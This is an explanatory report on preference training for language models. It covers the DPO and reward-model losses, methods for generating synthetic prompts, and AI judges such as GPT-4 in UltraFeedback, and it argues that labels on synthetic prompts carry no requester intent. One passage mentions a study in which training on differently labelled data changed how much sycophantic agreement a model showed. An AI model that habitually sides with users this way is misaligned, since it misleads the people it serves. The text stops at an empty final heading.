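# Preference data made from synthetic prompts and AI judges, when no real person made the request

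## Preference training, and what changes when nobody made the request

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer marked. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that responds to requests. People originally made the comparisons, but in many current pipelines other models make them, and models often write the prompts too. A training set can therefore contain tens of thousands of requests that no person made.

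A request normally comes from a requester, a person who writes a prompt because they want something from the answer. Their intent is what they want the answer to achieve, whether or not the prompt states it. A synthetic prompt, which a model writes to serve as training data, has no requester and so no intent. The missing intent hardly matters for "What is 17 times 24?", since the answer is 408 regardless, but it matters a great deal for "Make this email better", because the best answer depends on what the email is for.

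### From demonstrations to preference pairs

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text on a web page. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting text differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To address the mismatch, they trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models in three steps.

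The first step was instruction tuning. Contractors wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each prompt. Each ranking gives a set of preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, one labelled better ("chosen") and one worse ("rejected"). Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs. The researchers used pairs from about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that a contractor would prefer. In the last step, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant so that the reward model gave its answers high numbers. This step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

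Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this procedure to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the DPO loss

Getting from a pile of choices to a number for each answer takes an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use. It sets the chance that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ at

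$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,a)}}{e^{R(x,a)} + e^{R(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,a) - R(x,b)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $a$ beats $b$ when a judge picks $a$ over $b$. The hidden reward $R(x,a)$ measures how good answer $a$ is as a response to $x$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is one point higher wins about 73 percent of comparisons, and one whose reward is three points higher wins about 95 percent.

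Nobody can observe $R$, so developers fit an approximation $r_\phi$, a network with adjustable parameters $\phi$, by minimising

$$L_{\text{reward}}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,a_i) - r_\phi(x_i,b_i)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of preference pairs in the dataset, $x_i$ the prompt of pair number $i$, $a_i$ its chosen answer and $b_i$ its rejected one. The loss shrinks as the reward model places chosen answers further above rejected ones. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two assumptions behind this machinery, that only differences in reward matter and that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C will very probably prefer A to C), and adds that both fail in practice.

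Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Ordinary reinforcement learning from preferences maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_0$, usually the instruction-tuned model from the first step. A constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known exact solution to that problem,

$$\pi^\star(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

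in which $r$ is the reward, $\pi^\star(a \mid x)$ and $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the best model and the reference model give answer $a$ to prompt $x$, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^\star(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Estimating $Z(x)$ is expensive. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

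$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x_i,a_i) - s_\theta(x_i,b_i)\big), \qquad s_\theta(x,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}$$

with $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\theta$ its parameters. The score $s_\theta$ takes the place of the reward model's number, and it is positive when the model in training gives an answer a higher probability than the reference model does. Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round count for more.

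Neither loss contains a term for intent. The reward depends only on the words of the prompt and the answer, and two people can type the same words and want different things. Suppose many judges compare the same two answers, and a share $q$ of them picks answer A. The best-fitting reward gap is then $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is zero for an even split and about 0.85 when 70 percent pick A. In practice most pairs get only one label, and the averaging happens across similar prompts. The fitted reward in effect summarizes the judges' opinions, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise treats preference labels as samples from a population's preferences. The formulas don't specify who the judges are, whether people or models, or how much they know about what the prompt was for.

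### Three origins of a prompt

In some datasets, the person who makes the request also judges the answers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers ask one of Anthropic's models for help with any text-based task. The worker then saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, do something similar unpaid. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported more than 240,000 such votes in *Chatbot Arena*.

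Even this best case has weaknesses. Anthropic paid its crowdworkers to come up with requests, and roughly 20 of them produced about 80 percent of the data at one stage, so they probably had little real interest in some of what they asked for. Knowing one's own intent also doesn't help with checking facts. Bai and colleagues noticed that workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

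In other datasets, the person who wrote the prompt is real but has no part in judging the answers. Most InstructGPT prompts came from customers using OpenAI's Playground, a web interface for trying out models, and contractors ranked the answers. OpenAI told the contractors to infer what the customer intended as best they could and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor, who had only the prompt to go on, could misread what the customer meant. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, which measures their consistency but not how well they understood the customers, since two contractors could misread a prompt in the same way and still agree.

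Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers, judging conversations they had not written, agreed with the crowdworkers who had written them only about 63 percent of the time. But the team did not screen workers for the quality of their labels, and the disagreement combines carelessness, differences of taste and the workers' private knowledge of what they wanted. The figure therefore cannot show how much accuracy is lost when the requester is absent.

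Some studies ask judges for their own preferences instead of having them guess the requester's intent. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 university students compared pairs of answers to questions from a discussion platform and picked the one they would "like or endorse". This is a sensible way to study what readers enjoy, but the person who posted the question may have needed something else.

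Finally, there may never have been a person who wanted an answer. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave a model a short description of an imaginary person and had it write one question in that role. The model then answered its own question twice and picked the better answer. By default the dataset holds 60,000 samples. The clear gains from training on this data appeared where a model again did the judging. One of the trained models, Gemma-2-9B-it, rose from 51.1 to 69.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another language model compares answers with a reference, with scores here corrected for length. Its average on a group of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks barely moved, from 74.28 to 74.41.

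People sometimes write prompts without needing the answers. To get InstructGPT started, OpenAI asked contractors to invent prompts. For some of these, the contractors could choose "an arbitrary task", as long as the tasks were varied.

At first, human raters judged answers to prompts that other people had written. AI judges, which are language models that score or compare answers, then took over much of this work because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. *ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used AI judges at scale. Preference data later came to include model-written prompts as well, which *SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) had used for instruction tuning.

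### The same record in every case

Once the judging is over, very little of this history survives in the data.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompt | Who picked the better answer | What the training file keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | a crowdworker asking for help | the same crowdworker | prompt, chosen, rejected |
| Ouyang and colleagues | mostly OpenAI customers | a contractor | prompt, chosen, rejected |
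| Yin and colleagues | a model playing a persona | the same model | prompt, chosen, rejected |

Developers can therefore combine all three kinds in one file, and they do. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the sources of the 200,000 prompts in the preference set for its "Think" models. WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, supplied 40,701. Another 21,755 came from five sets of prompts that a model wrote as various personas, and 32,778 came from UltraFeedback, whose own sources are mixed. DPO computes the loss the same way for every record.

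No person or model compared the answers in that dataset. A large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote every answer labeled "chosen", and a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote every answer labeled "rejected". The developers reasoned that a model learns more from a reliable gap in quality between two answers than from the quality of either one, and the results support this for reasoning skills. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 57.6 to 62.7. The score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, fell from 77.9 to 75.9. This small drop is consistent with labels that carry information about ability but none about what a requester asked for.

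The way preference data is labelled can affect how a model treats its users, even when the format is identical. *Olmo 3* also describes "Instruct" models, which skip the long reasoning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the preference data behind Olmo 3 into 125,000 pairs labelled by model size, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 longer conversations. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement (habitually siding with the user) than training on the size-labelled pairs alone.

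When the person who made a request also judged the responses, the label is evidence of what at least one person who sent those words wanted. When the requester didn't judge, the label is a guess about what they wanted, which is right or wrong even if nobody ever finds out. A label on a synthetic prompt can't be right or wrong in this way, because nobody made the request. Yet the trained model will answer people who do want something, and it will interpret their requests using habits it learned from the labels. What can a model learn from such labels about how to understand a request?

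### Where the missing requester matters

For part of the training data, the lack of a real requester is not a problem. In the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, a program checks each answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution. Students learn from textbook exercises that nobody requested either, because a correct solution is correct for anyone.

Precise instructions, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs, are an intermediate case. Software can check whether a response meets the limit without knowing why anyone set it. But when the Olmo developers trained only on such instructions, scores on IFEval rose while scores on AlpacaEval fell. Mixing in other tasks, including general chat scored by an AI judge, removed the trade-off. A model can evidently get better at meeting stated limits while its answers get worse in other respects, at least by an AI judge's scores.

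The difficulty is greatest when a good answer depends on why the person asked. OpenAI's researchers wrote sample prompts to resemble their customers' requests, and one of them asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Someone worn out by long hours needs a different list from someone who is bored, and neither list suits a person who has already decided to resign and wants to be talked out of it. A judge that sees only the prompt can reward a list for being clear and varied, but not for fitting the person's situation. If a model wrote the prompt, there is no person whose situation would make one list the right one.

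Open-ended requests like these are common. When OpenAI's contractors sorted the InstructGPT prompts by use, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57 percent, while classification and question answering, where an answer is easier to check, made up about 18 percent. The exact shares may not hold today, because for most of the project OpenAI drew the customers who wrote these prompts from a waitlist that began with its own employees. *Olmo 3*, drawing on more recent research into how people use chatbots, names seeking advice and recalling information as the main everyday uses.

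## How models write the prompts

People make requests because they need something, but a model has no such need and soon repeats itself unless it is given another starting point. When Yin and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B-it write 10,000 prompts with no further guidance, 45.7 percent were repeats, and four nearly identical requests for a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* appeared a total of 744 times. Pipelines therefore supply a seed, which may be a set of example tasks, an older prompt, a topic, an imaginary person or a finished text. The seed largely determines what the prompts are about, and a filter then selects which ones to keep.

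### Self-Instruct

Wang and colleagues started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each an instruction with one worked example. They then used the original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, to repeatedly add tasks to this pool.

1. The program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 wrote in earlier rounds, and GPT-3 continues the list with new ones.
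2. GPT-3 labels each new instruction as a classification task (one whose answer comes from a short list of labels) or as something else. For guidance it gets 12 classification instructions and 19 others.
3. GPT-3 writes instances of the task, each an input with its output. Normally it writes the input first. For classification this order gave lopsided data: for a task about spotting grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences without any. There it writes the possible labels first, and then an input to match each label.
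4. The program filters the results and adds the surviving tasks to the pool.

The main filter is a test of wording. ROUGE-L compares two texts by the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

where $L$ is the length of that shared sequence and $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the two texts in words. A new instruction enters the pool only if its score against every existing instruction is below 0.7. Suppose that the pool contains "Write a short poem about autumn". The instruction "Write a short poem about my late father" shares five words with it in order, which gives 10/14, or 0.71, and the filter rejects it. "Compose some brief verses on the fall season" shares none and gets in. The test keeps the wording varied, but it can discard a request with a new purpose and admit an old one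 in different words.

Wang and colleagues also dropped instructions containing words such as "image" or "graph", which a text-only model usually can't handle, and instances with the same input but different outputs. The second rule was presumably meant to remove contradictions, but two different outputs can both be good answers, depending on what the person wants.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. One of the researchers then checked 200 instructions, with one instance of each, and judged that 92 percent described a valid task, 79 percent had a suitable input and 58 percent had a correct output. Only 54 percent met all three criteria. A task counted as valid if it made sense, whether or not anybody would want it done. One published output is a letter in which a pet complains that its owner has become less affectionate. Somebody might want such a letter as a joke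 or for a children's book, but nobody in the data asked for it.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data still raised its score on 119 unseen benchmark tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by ROUGE-L against reference answers. An early InstructGPT model scored 40.8. Much of the gain came from learning to respond to an instruction at all, since the original GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant and repetitive text. This was supervised instruction tuning, with one output per prompt and no judge. Later pipelines sampled several answers to each prompt and added a judge.

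### Rewriting prompts to make them harder

Stanford researchers reused the 175 seed tasks with a newer OpenAI model to make the 52,000 examples behind Alpaca, an early open chat model. *WizardLM* (2023) started with Alpaca's examples and applied a method called Evol-Instruct, in which ChatGPT rewrites each prompt into a more demanding one. In every round, the program picks one of six operations at random. Five complicate the existing prompt by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making general terms concrete, requiring more reasoning steps, or attaching complicated input such as XML data. The sixth has ChatGPT write a new, rarer prompt in the same field. Four rounds produced 250,000 prompts.

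Under the rewriting instructions, ChatGPT must make the prompt "a bit harder to handle" for well-known AI systems while keeping it reasonable and understandable to people. A rewrite may add only 10 to 20 words, so that the difficulty rises gradually.

Constraints in synthetic prompts often serve no purpose. A person who asks for at most 200 words usually has a reason, and that reason determines how to treat the limit. If an application form accepts no more than 200 words, 205 is a failure and 150 is fine. If the person only wanted something quick to read, 205 words would do, and cutting an important point to reach 200 would be a mistake. When ChatGPT adds the same limit because a program randomly picked the operation "add a constraint", there is no such reason to determine how strict the limit is or what takes priority when it conflicts with the rest of the prompt.

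The filter doesn't check whether anyone would have a reason to make the request either. It discards a rewrite if ChatGPT finds that it adds nothing to the original, if the answer to it contains only punctuation and filler words, or if it has copied phrases such as "rewritten prompt" from the instructions. It also discards a rewrite if the answer contains the word "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, on the assumption that the model struggled. A short apology is also a natural reply to a prompt that lacks essential information, so this rule probably removes some of the prompts that call for a clarifying question.

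Harder prompts seem to make better training material. *WizardLM* compares a model trained on 70,000 evolved prompts with Vicuna, whose developers trained it on 70,000 conversations shared by real users. Ten human annotators ranked the answers, and the win rate of the model trained on evolved prompts was 12.4 percentage points higher on the WizardLM team's test set and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's. A model can evidently learn to handle several demands at once from invented requests. The annotators had not written the test prompts, though, so the comparison shows which answers looked better to an outside reader.

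What counts as a harder prompt also depends on the field. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a stricter limit on running time is a meaningful addition to a programming task but doesn't suit ordinary chat. Its method still aims for complexity, but it has a model list possible ways of complicating each prompt, carry out a plan based on them, and then repair any unreasonable parts.

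Some pipelines use code to assemble constraints so that code can also check whether answers meet them. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), from a team at Tencent, describes a pool of constraint templates, each with code that tests whether an answer complies. The team took seed prompts from WildChat and Alpaca and added random combinations of these constraints, after checking for conflicts such as two rules about how the reply must begin. A model added constraints on style and tone. The results still included what the team calls "unreasonable constraints or nonsensical queries", such as a prompt that demands both a very short answer and four sections. The team listed seven typical faults and had a model screen the prompts for them. Such screening can catch conflicting constraints, but it misses pointless ones that don't conflict with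 anything. According to the same paper, the developers of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, also added machine-checkable constraints to existing prompts.

### Starting from topics, or from an empty turn

*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes UltraChat, a set of about 1.5 million conversations that contains no human queries. For questions about the world, ChatGPT named 30 broad topics, then 30 to 50 subtopics for each, then ten questions for each subtopic and ten more for each of those questions. It wrote questions in a similar way about the 10,000 entities from Wikidata, a public database, that Wikipedia articles mention most often. For writing tasks, ChatGPT produced instructions for 20 kinds of text, then added detail to about 80 percent of them. For tasks on existing material, it wrote five instructions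 for each of 10,000 passages from the web.

One copy of ChatGPT then continued each conversation as the user while another answered. The copy playing the user tended to start acting like an assistant, so Ding and colleagues gave it various personalities and, in writing tasks, repeated that the main purpose of the conversation was to produce and refine a piece of writing. For a cover letter, this gives the simulated user only the goal of getting a letter, whereas a real person wants the job and judges a draft by whether it might help to get it.

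The team filtered mostly for variety and surface realism. For example, they removed excessively polite remarks such as "Thank you" to make the user's turns more lifelike. Cui and colleagues later took some of UltraFeedback's prompts from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, so prompts of both kinds have probably reached newer models such as Olmo 3 through UltraFeedback.

Another method uses no seeds. A chat model receives text in a fixed layout, with a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's words, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because a language model continues the text it is given, the model wrote the kind of query that usually follows that marker. Repeating this produced 4 million instructions, which the same model then answered.

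A little notation shows what such a query lacks. A real prompt arises when a person with some intent $g$ puts it into words $x$, so that the overall probability of seeing the prompt $x$ is

$$p(x) = \sum_g p(g)\,p(x \mid g)$$

where $p(g)$ is the share of requesters who have intent $g$, and $p(x \mid g)$ is the chance that someone with that intent types exactly $x$. A model trained on many prompts can approximate $p(x)$, and Magpie samples from the approximation. No step ever selects a $g$. Nor do the prompts by themselves reveal how common each intent is, because many different mixtures of intents would produce the same prompts.

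Magpie's prompts may resemble real ones more than prompts built up from a list do. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has implicitly memorised the kinds of instructions in its training data. When they had a smaller Llama model sort the queries by type, more than half were requests for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. They consider this mix close to what people really ask for.

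Magpie also uses models to filter its prompts before any answers are judged. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rates each prompt for difficulty and for quality, from "very poor" to "excellent", and a measure of semantic distance identifies near-duplicates. To make preference pairs, the researchers select a small share of the highest-rated prompts, sample several answers to each, and pair the answers that a reward model scores highest and lowest.

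### Working backwards from an answer

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, reversed the usual order by starting with answers and generating instructions for them. They took 502,133 passages that people had written for the web and treated each as the answer to an unknown instruction. They trained a Llama model on 3,200 human examples to predict an instruction from an answer, then used it to guess the instruction for each passage. They also trained the same base model on the same examples to predict answers from instructions, and used it to rate each pair of instruction and passage on a five-point scale. A cutoff of 4 left 195,043 pairs, and a cutoff of 4.5 left only 41,821, or about 8 percent of the original set.

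In Li and colleagues' experiments, adding more unfiltered pairs did not improve the model, while adding strictly filtered pairs improved it steadily. The strictest filter also cut the average length of the guessed instructions from 352 characters to 115, closer to the average of 148 in the human examples.

When a model writes a request to fit an existing web page, the real purpose behind the pair is that of the page's author, who wanted to teach, sell or entertain. A recipe's author, for example, wanted readers to be able to cook the dish, and the model invents a reader who asked for exactly that recipe. Real requests come before their answers, and a competent answer can still miss what the person wanted. Pairs made in reverse contain few such cases, and the filter removes those where the mismatch is visible.

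### Personas and invented motives

Other pipelines start with a description of an imaginary person. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, derived a billion such descriptions from web data. Yin and colleagues drew personas at random from this collection and told the model that each prompt should be "informative and specific". The share of repeated prompts fell from 45.7 to 0.7 percent. Training on the persona prompts gave a win rate of 72.3 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 62.5 percent for prompts without personas and 55.8 percent for prompts from UltraFeedback. In all three cases, the model generated and judged its own answers. Yin and colleagues suspect that the UltraFeedback result was lower because the prompts included mathematical and reasoning problems that the model could not judge correctly.

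A persona supplies a topic and a vocabulary, but rarely a situation. For example, one persona is a newly hired general counsel, or chief lawyer, at TurpCo Industries. In this role, the model wrote a prompt asking for a detailed report on the company's main legal risks in the next fiscal year. A real general counsel would know what the company makes and where, and would probably have had a reason to ask that week. One of the two answers opens with data privacy and the other with environmental rules for the company's manufacturing, and the model ranked the environmental one higher. Whether that ranking was right depends on whether TurpCo has factories, which no one can determine because the company exists only in the persona's one-line description.

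Developers still use persona prompts, as in the preference data for Olmo 3, but Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Real to Synthetic*, come closer to giving a prompt a purpose. Given a web document, a Llama model invents a user who might have read it and a reason for asking an AI system, then writes the instruction that user would most likely send. From an article on testing thyroid samples, for instance, it produced a medical researcher who wants a more accurate diagnostic tool for cancer, and a prompt asking how to design one. The resulting dataset, SynthQuestions, contains a million prompts.

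The approach seems to help. A model trained on 100,000 prompts from the full pipeline won 15.6 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 10.6 to 10.9 percent for models trained on prompts that a model had written from example instructions alone. But those other prompts were written without the documents, the users or the motivations, so the gain could come entirely from the documents, which bring in varied facts and subjects.

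An invented motive is also only one of many possible guesses. Zhu and colleagues wrote sample scenes for real prompts to show the model what to do. One prompt was a request for the fastest legal way to turn $100 into as much money as possible, and in the scene, it comes from a high-school student who needs money for hobbies. Nothing in the prompt refers to school or hobbies, and an adult behind on rent could have sent the same words. To make preference pairs, the team had a model write five answers to each instruction and a reward model score them, but they don't describe using the invented motive in this step. A judge that was given the motive could check answers against it, even though no real person held it.

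### How synthetic prompts differ from real ones

The most precise recent measurements come from research on search and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares 1,000 logged queries from a Danish system with three synthetic sets of the same size. GPT-5.2 wrote the first set. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the second in keyword style and made the third by rewriting GPT-5.2's queries as ordinary conversational questions.

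| | Real users | GPT-5.2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, keywords | GPT-3.5 Turbo, conversational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Median length in words | 5.5 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| One word only | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Two or three words | 18.5% | 0.2% | 10.9% | 0.6% |
| Four to seven words | 42.2% | 4.3% | 57.9% | 8.5% |

Only 21 percent of the real queries were well-formed sentences. The keyword set nearly matches real queries in average length, but it has almost none of the one-word queries that are hardest to interpret. Asking a model for short prompts corrects the average length more easily than the variation in length. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also found that real queries were shorter than synthetic ones, though it used only 82 queries, 31 of them synthetic.

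Questions that a model writes from a set of documents are also more likely than real ones to be answerable from those documents. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), the synthetic questions were answerable by definition and spread across the whole collection, while real users kept asking about a few matters such as class schedules, exam deadlines and forms. Nearly half of the real questions needed live data or an explicit refusal because the documents did not fully cover them.

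*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compares four sets of human questions with synthetic counterparts. In three sets, the synthetic questions were generally more specific and technical, while the human ones were often general or vague. In the fourth, SQuAD, the human questions were very specific. Crowdworkers wrote them while looking at a passage and had no need for the answers. This suggests that synthetic prompts are precise partly because they are written with the answer already in view, and not only because of the model's style.

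These findings may not carry over fully to chat. People type more into a chatbot than into a search box, and may paste in a whole document. Many chat prompts also do not start from a text that contains the answer. Synthetic chat prompts aren't always longer. Those of Yin and colleagues were shorter than UltraFeedback's, although UltraFeedback is itself partly synthetic.

Zhu and colleagues filtered chat prompts with a Llama model that gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities: a specific output, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Of about 690,000 prompts from existing collections, some 29,000, or 4 percent, earned all seven points, compared with 45 percent of the prompts from their own pipeline. This is only a rough comparison of people and models, and it overstates the difference, because the pipeline's model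 was given top-scoring prompts as examples and because the "human" collections included UltraChat, which is also model-written.

The team also discarded generated prompts with fewer than three points, since prompts that fail on specificity, problem-solving and technical accuracy tend to be "unclear or ambiguous". Fewer than 1 percent of the generated prompts scored that low. "Make this email better" would probably lose points for domain knowledge, complexity and technical accuracy, and perhaps for specificity, even though many people want help improving their emails.

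## How AI judges turn prompts into preference data

A prompt becomes preference data once it has at least two answers and a judgment of which is better. In UltraFeedback, a dataset that Cui and colleagues first released in 2023, a varied pool of models wrote the answers and GPT-4 judged them. Some of the prompts came from people who wanted an answer and some from models, but GPT-4 rated the answers in the same way wherever the prompt came from.

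### Where UltraFeedback's prompts came from

Cui and colleagues collected prompts from six existing datasets and removed 48 that overlapped with their test questions, which left 63,967.

| Source | Prompts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 20,000 | people who shared their ChatGPT conversations |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | ChatGPT, making older prompts harder |
| UltraChat | 10,000 | ChatGPT, mostly starting from topics |
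| FLAN, TruthfulQA and FalseQA | about 24,000 together | research datasets |

Only the ShareGPT prompts, a little under a third of the total, reliably came from people who wrote them for their own purposes. These absent requesters had no part in judging UltraFeedback's answers.

The research datasets had no requesters in this sense, but many of their prompts have a clear standard for a good answer. FLAN consists of older language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and FalseQA contains questions with a false premise, which a good answer should point out. The 20,000 prompts from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat often have neither a requester nor such a standard.

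### Four answers and sixteen ratings

For each prompt, a program picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 and Google's Bard down to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. The pool included several sizes of the same model family. The larger models in a family usually write better answers than the smaller ones, but in much the same style. Each style therefore appears in both good and bad answers, so a model trained on the data can't use style to predict quality.

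The program also gave each answering model an instruction that the prompt's author never wrote. Cui and colleagues wrote the first of these "principles" by hand and had GPT-4 produce more. One is to express doubt with words such as "I guess", and another is to end with a confidence percentage. The principles make the answers more varied, but two answers can then differ because of an instruction unrelated to the request.

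GPT-4 then read the prompt with all four answers and rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the answer expresses the right amount of uncertainty) and helpfulness. It rated each aspect separately, using a written description of what each score means, and gave a reason for every rating. Cui and colleagues expected separate ratings to be less ambiguous than one overall score, and expected GPT-4 to rate more consistently when it saw the four answers together.

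In a separate step, GPT-4 critiqued each answer individually, as a teacher would, and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. Altogether, it produced more than a million ratings and comments on 255,864 answers.

### From ratings to pairs

Cui and colleagues averaged the four ratings to get one score per answer:

$$s(a) = \frac{s_1(a) + s_2(a) + s_3(a) + s_4(a)}{4}$$

where $s_1(a)$ to $s_4(a)$ are the ratings of answer $a$ on the four aspects. Suppose that a prompt asks for a short history of a town, and that GPT-4 gives these invented ratings:

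| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.50 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.00 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.25 |

Four answers make six possible pairs, and in each pair the chosen answer is the one with the higher average score. Across the whole dataset, this would give about 384,000 pairs. Cui and colleagues used 340,025 to train their reward model, and ties probably account for most of the difference.

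Their reward model also learned from the size of the gap. Its loss for a pair is the usual reward-model loss with one extra term, $m$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b) - m\big)$$

where $m$ is the gap between the scores of the chosen answer $a$ and the rejected answer $b$, rescaled to be at most 1. The larger the gap, the further ahead the model has to place the chosen answer to reach the same loss.

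A later "binarized" version of UltraFeedback keeps one pair per prompt. The top-scoring answer is the chosen one, and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three. In the example, A is always chosen, and B, C and D are equally likely to be paired with it. A and B would have tied if GPT-4 had given B one more point on any aspect. But the standard DPO loss has no term for the score gap, so A's narrow lead over B counts the same as its clear lead over D.

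The average also weights every criterion equally for every prompt, although the right weights depend on what the answer is for. Suppose answer A is the fullest but gets a date wrong, while B is shorter and correct. Someone curious about the town may well prefer A. Someone writing the text for a memorial plaque needs the dates to be right and would give truthfulness more weight. If truthfulness counts twice, A and B tie, and if it counts three times, B wins.

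### The vitamin D question

Cui and colleagues publish one full example, in which a ShareGPT user asked "what's the general consensus best time to take vitamin D supplements". Four models answered, and GPT-4 rated how well each followed the instruction.

| Answering model | Approximate length | Main advice | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 45 words | morning or afternoon | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 100 words | with a meal containing healthy fats, and perhaps in the morning | 4 |
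| UltraLM-13B | 185 words | morning or early afternoon, with notes on sunlight, doses and other medicines | 5 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 280 words | it depends, with four guidelines on mornings, sun exposure, meals and routine | 5 |

All four also recommend consulting a health professional. GPT-4's reason for the 3 was that Falcon's answer lacked detail and did not discuss the factors that might affect the best time. It described its own answer as almost fully in line with the instruction but needing more detail on those factors. It praised both longer answers for considering various factors.

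These ratings make sense for someone who wants an overview of everything that could affect the timing. But the user asked for the consensus, in one casual line without a question mark. Someone who asks that way may only want to know whether to take the tablets at breakfast. For that person, the advice about fat in the second sentence of GPT-4's answer is enough. LLaMA2 gives the same advice third in its list of guidelines, and UltraLM recommends taking the supplement with a meal only to people who get little sunlight.

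The longer answers could still be better for someone else. Only UltraLM's answer includes the fact that other medicines can affect the timing, which matters to anyone taking them. Cui and colleagues write that GPT-4 "accurately points out the lack of details" in the two shorter answers. Whether any detail was missing depends on what the user wanted to know, and GPT-4 and the researchers had only the question to judge that from.

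In this case a real person made the request, and they may have revealed how much detail they needed. If they replied to ChatGPT's original answer with "thanks" or "so breakfast is fine?", that would be some evidence. But UltraFeedback contains only single exchanges, so GPT-4 never saw a reply.

### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

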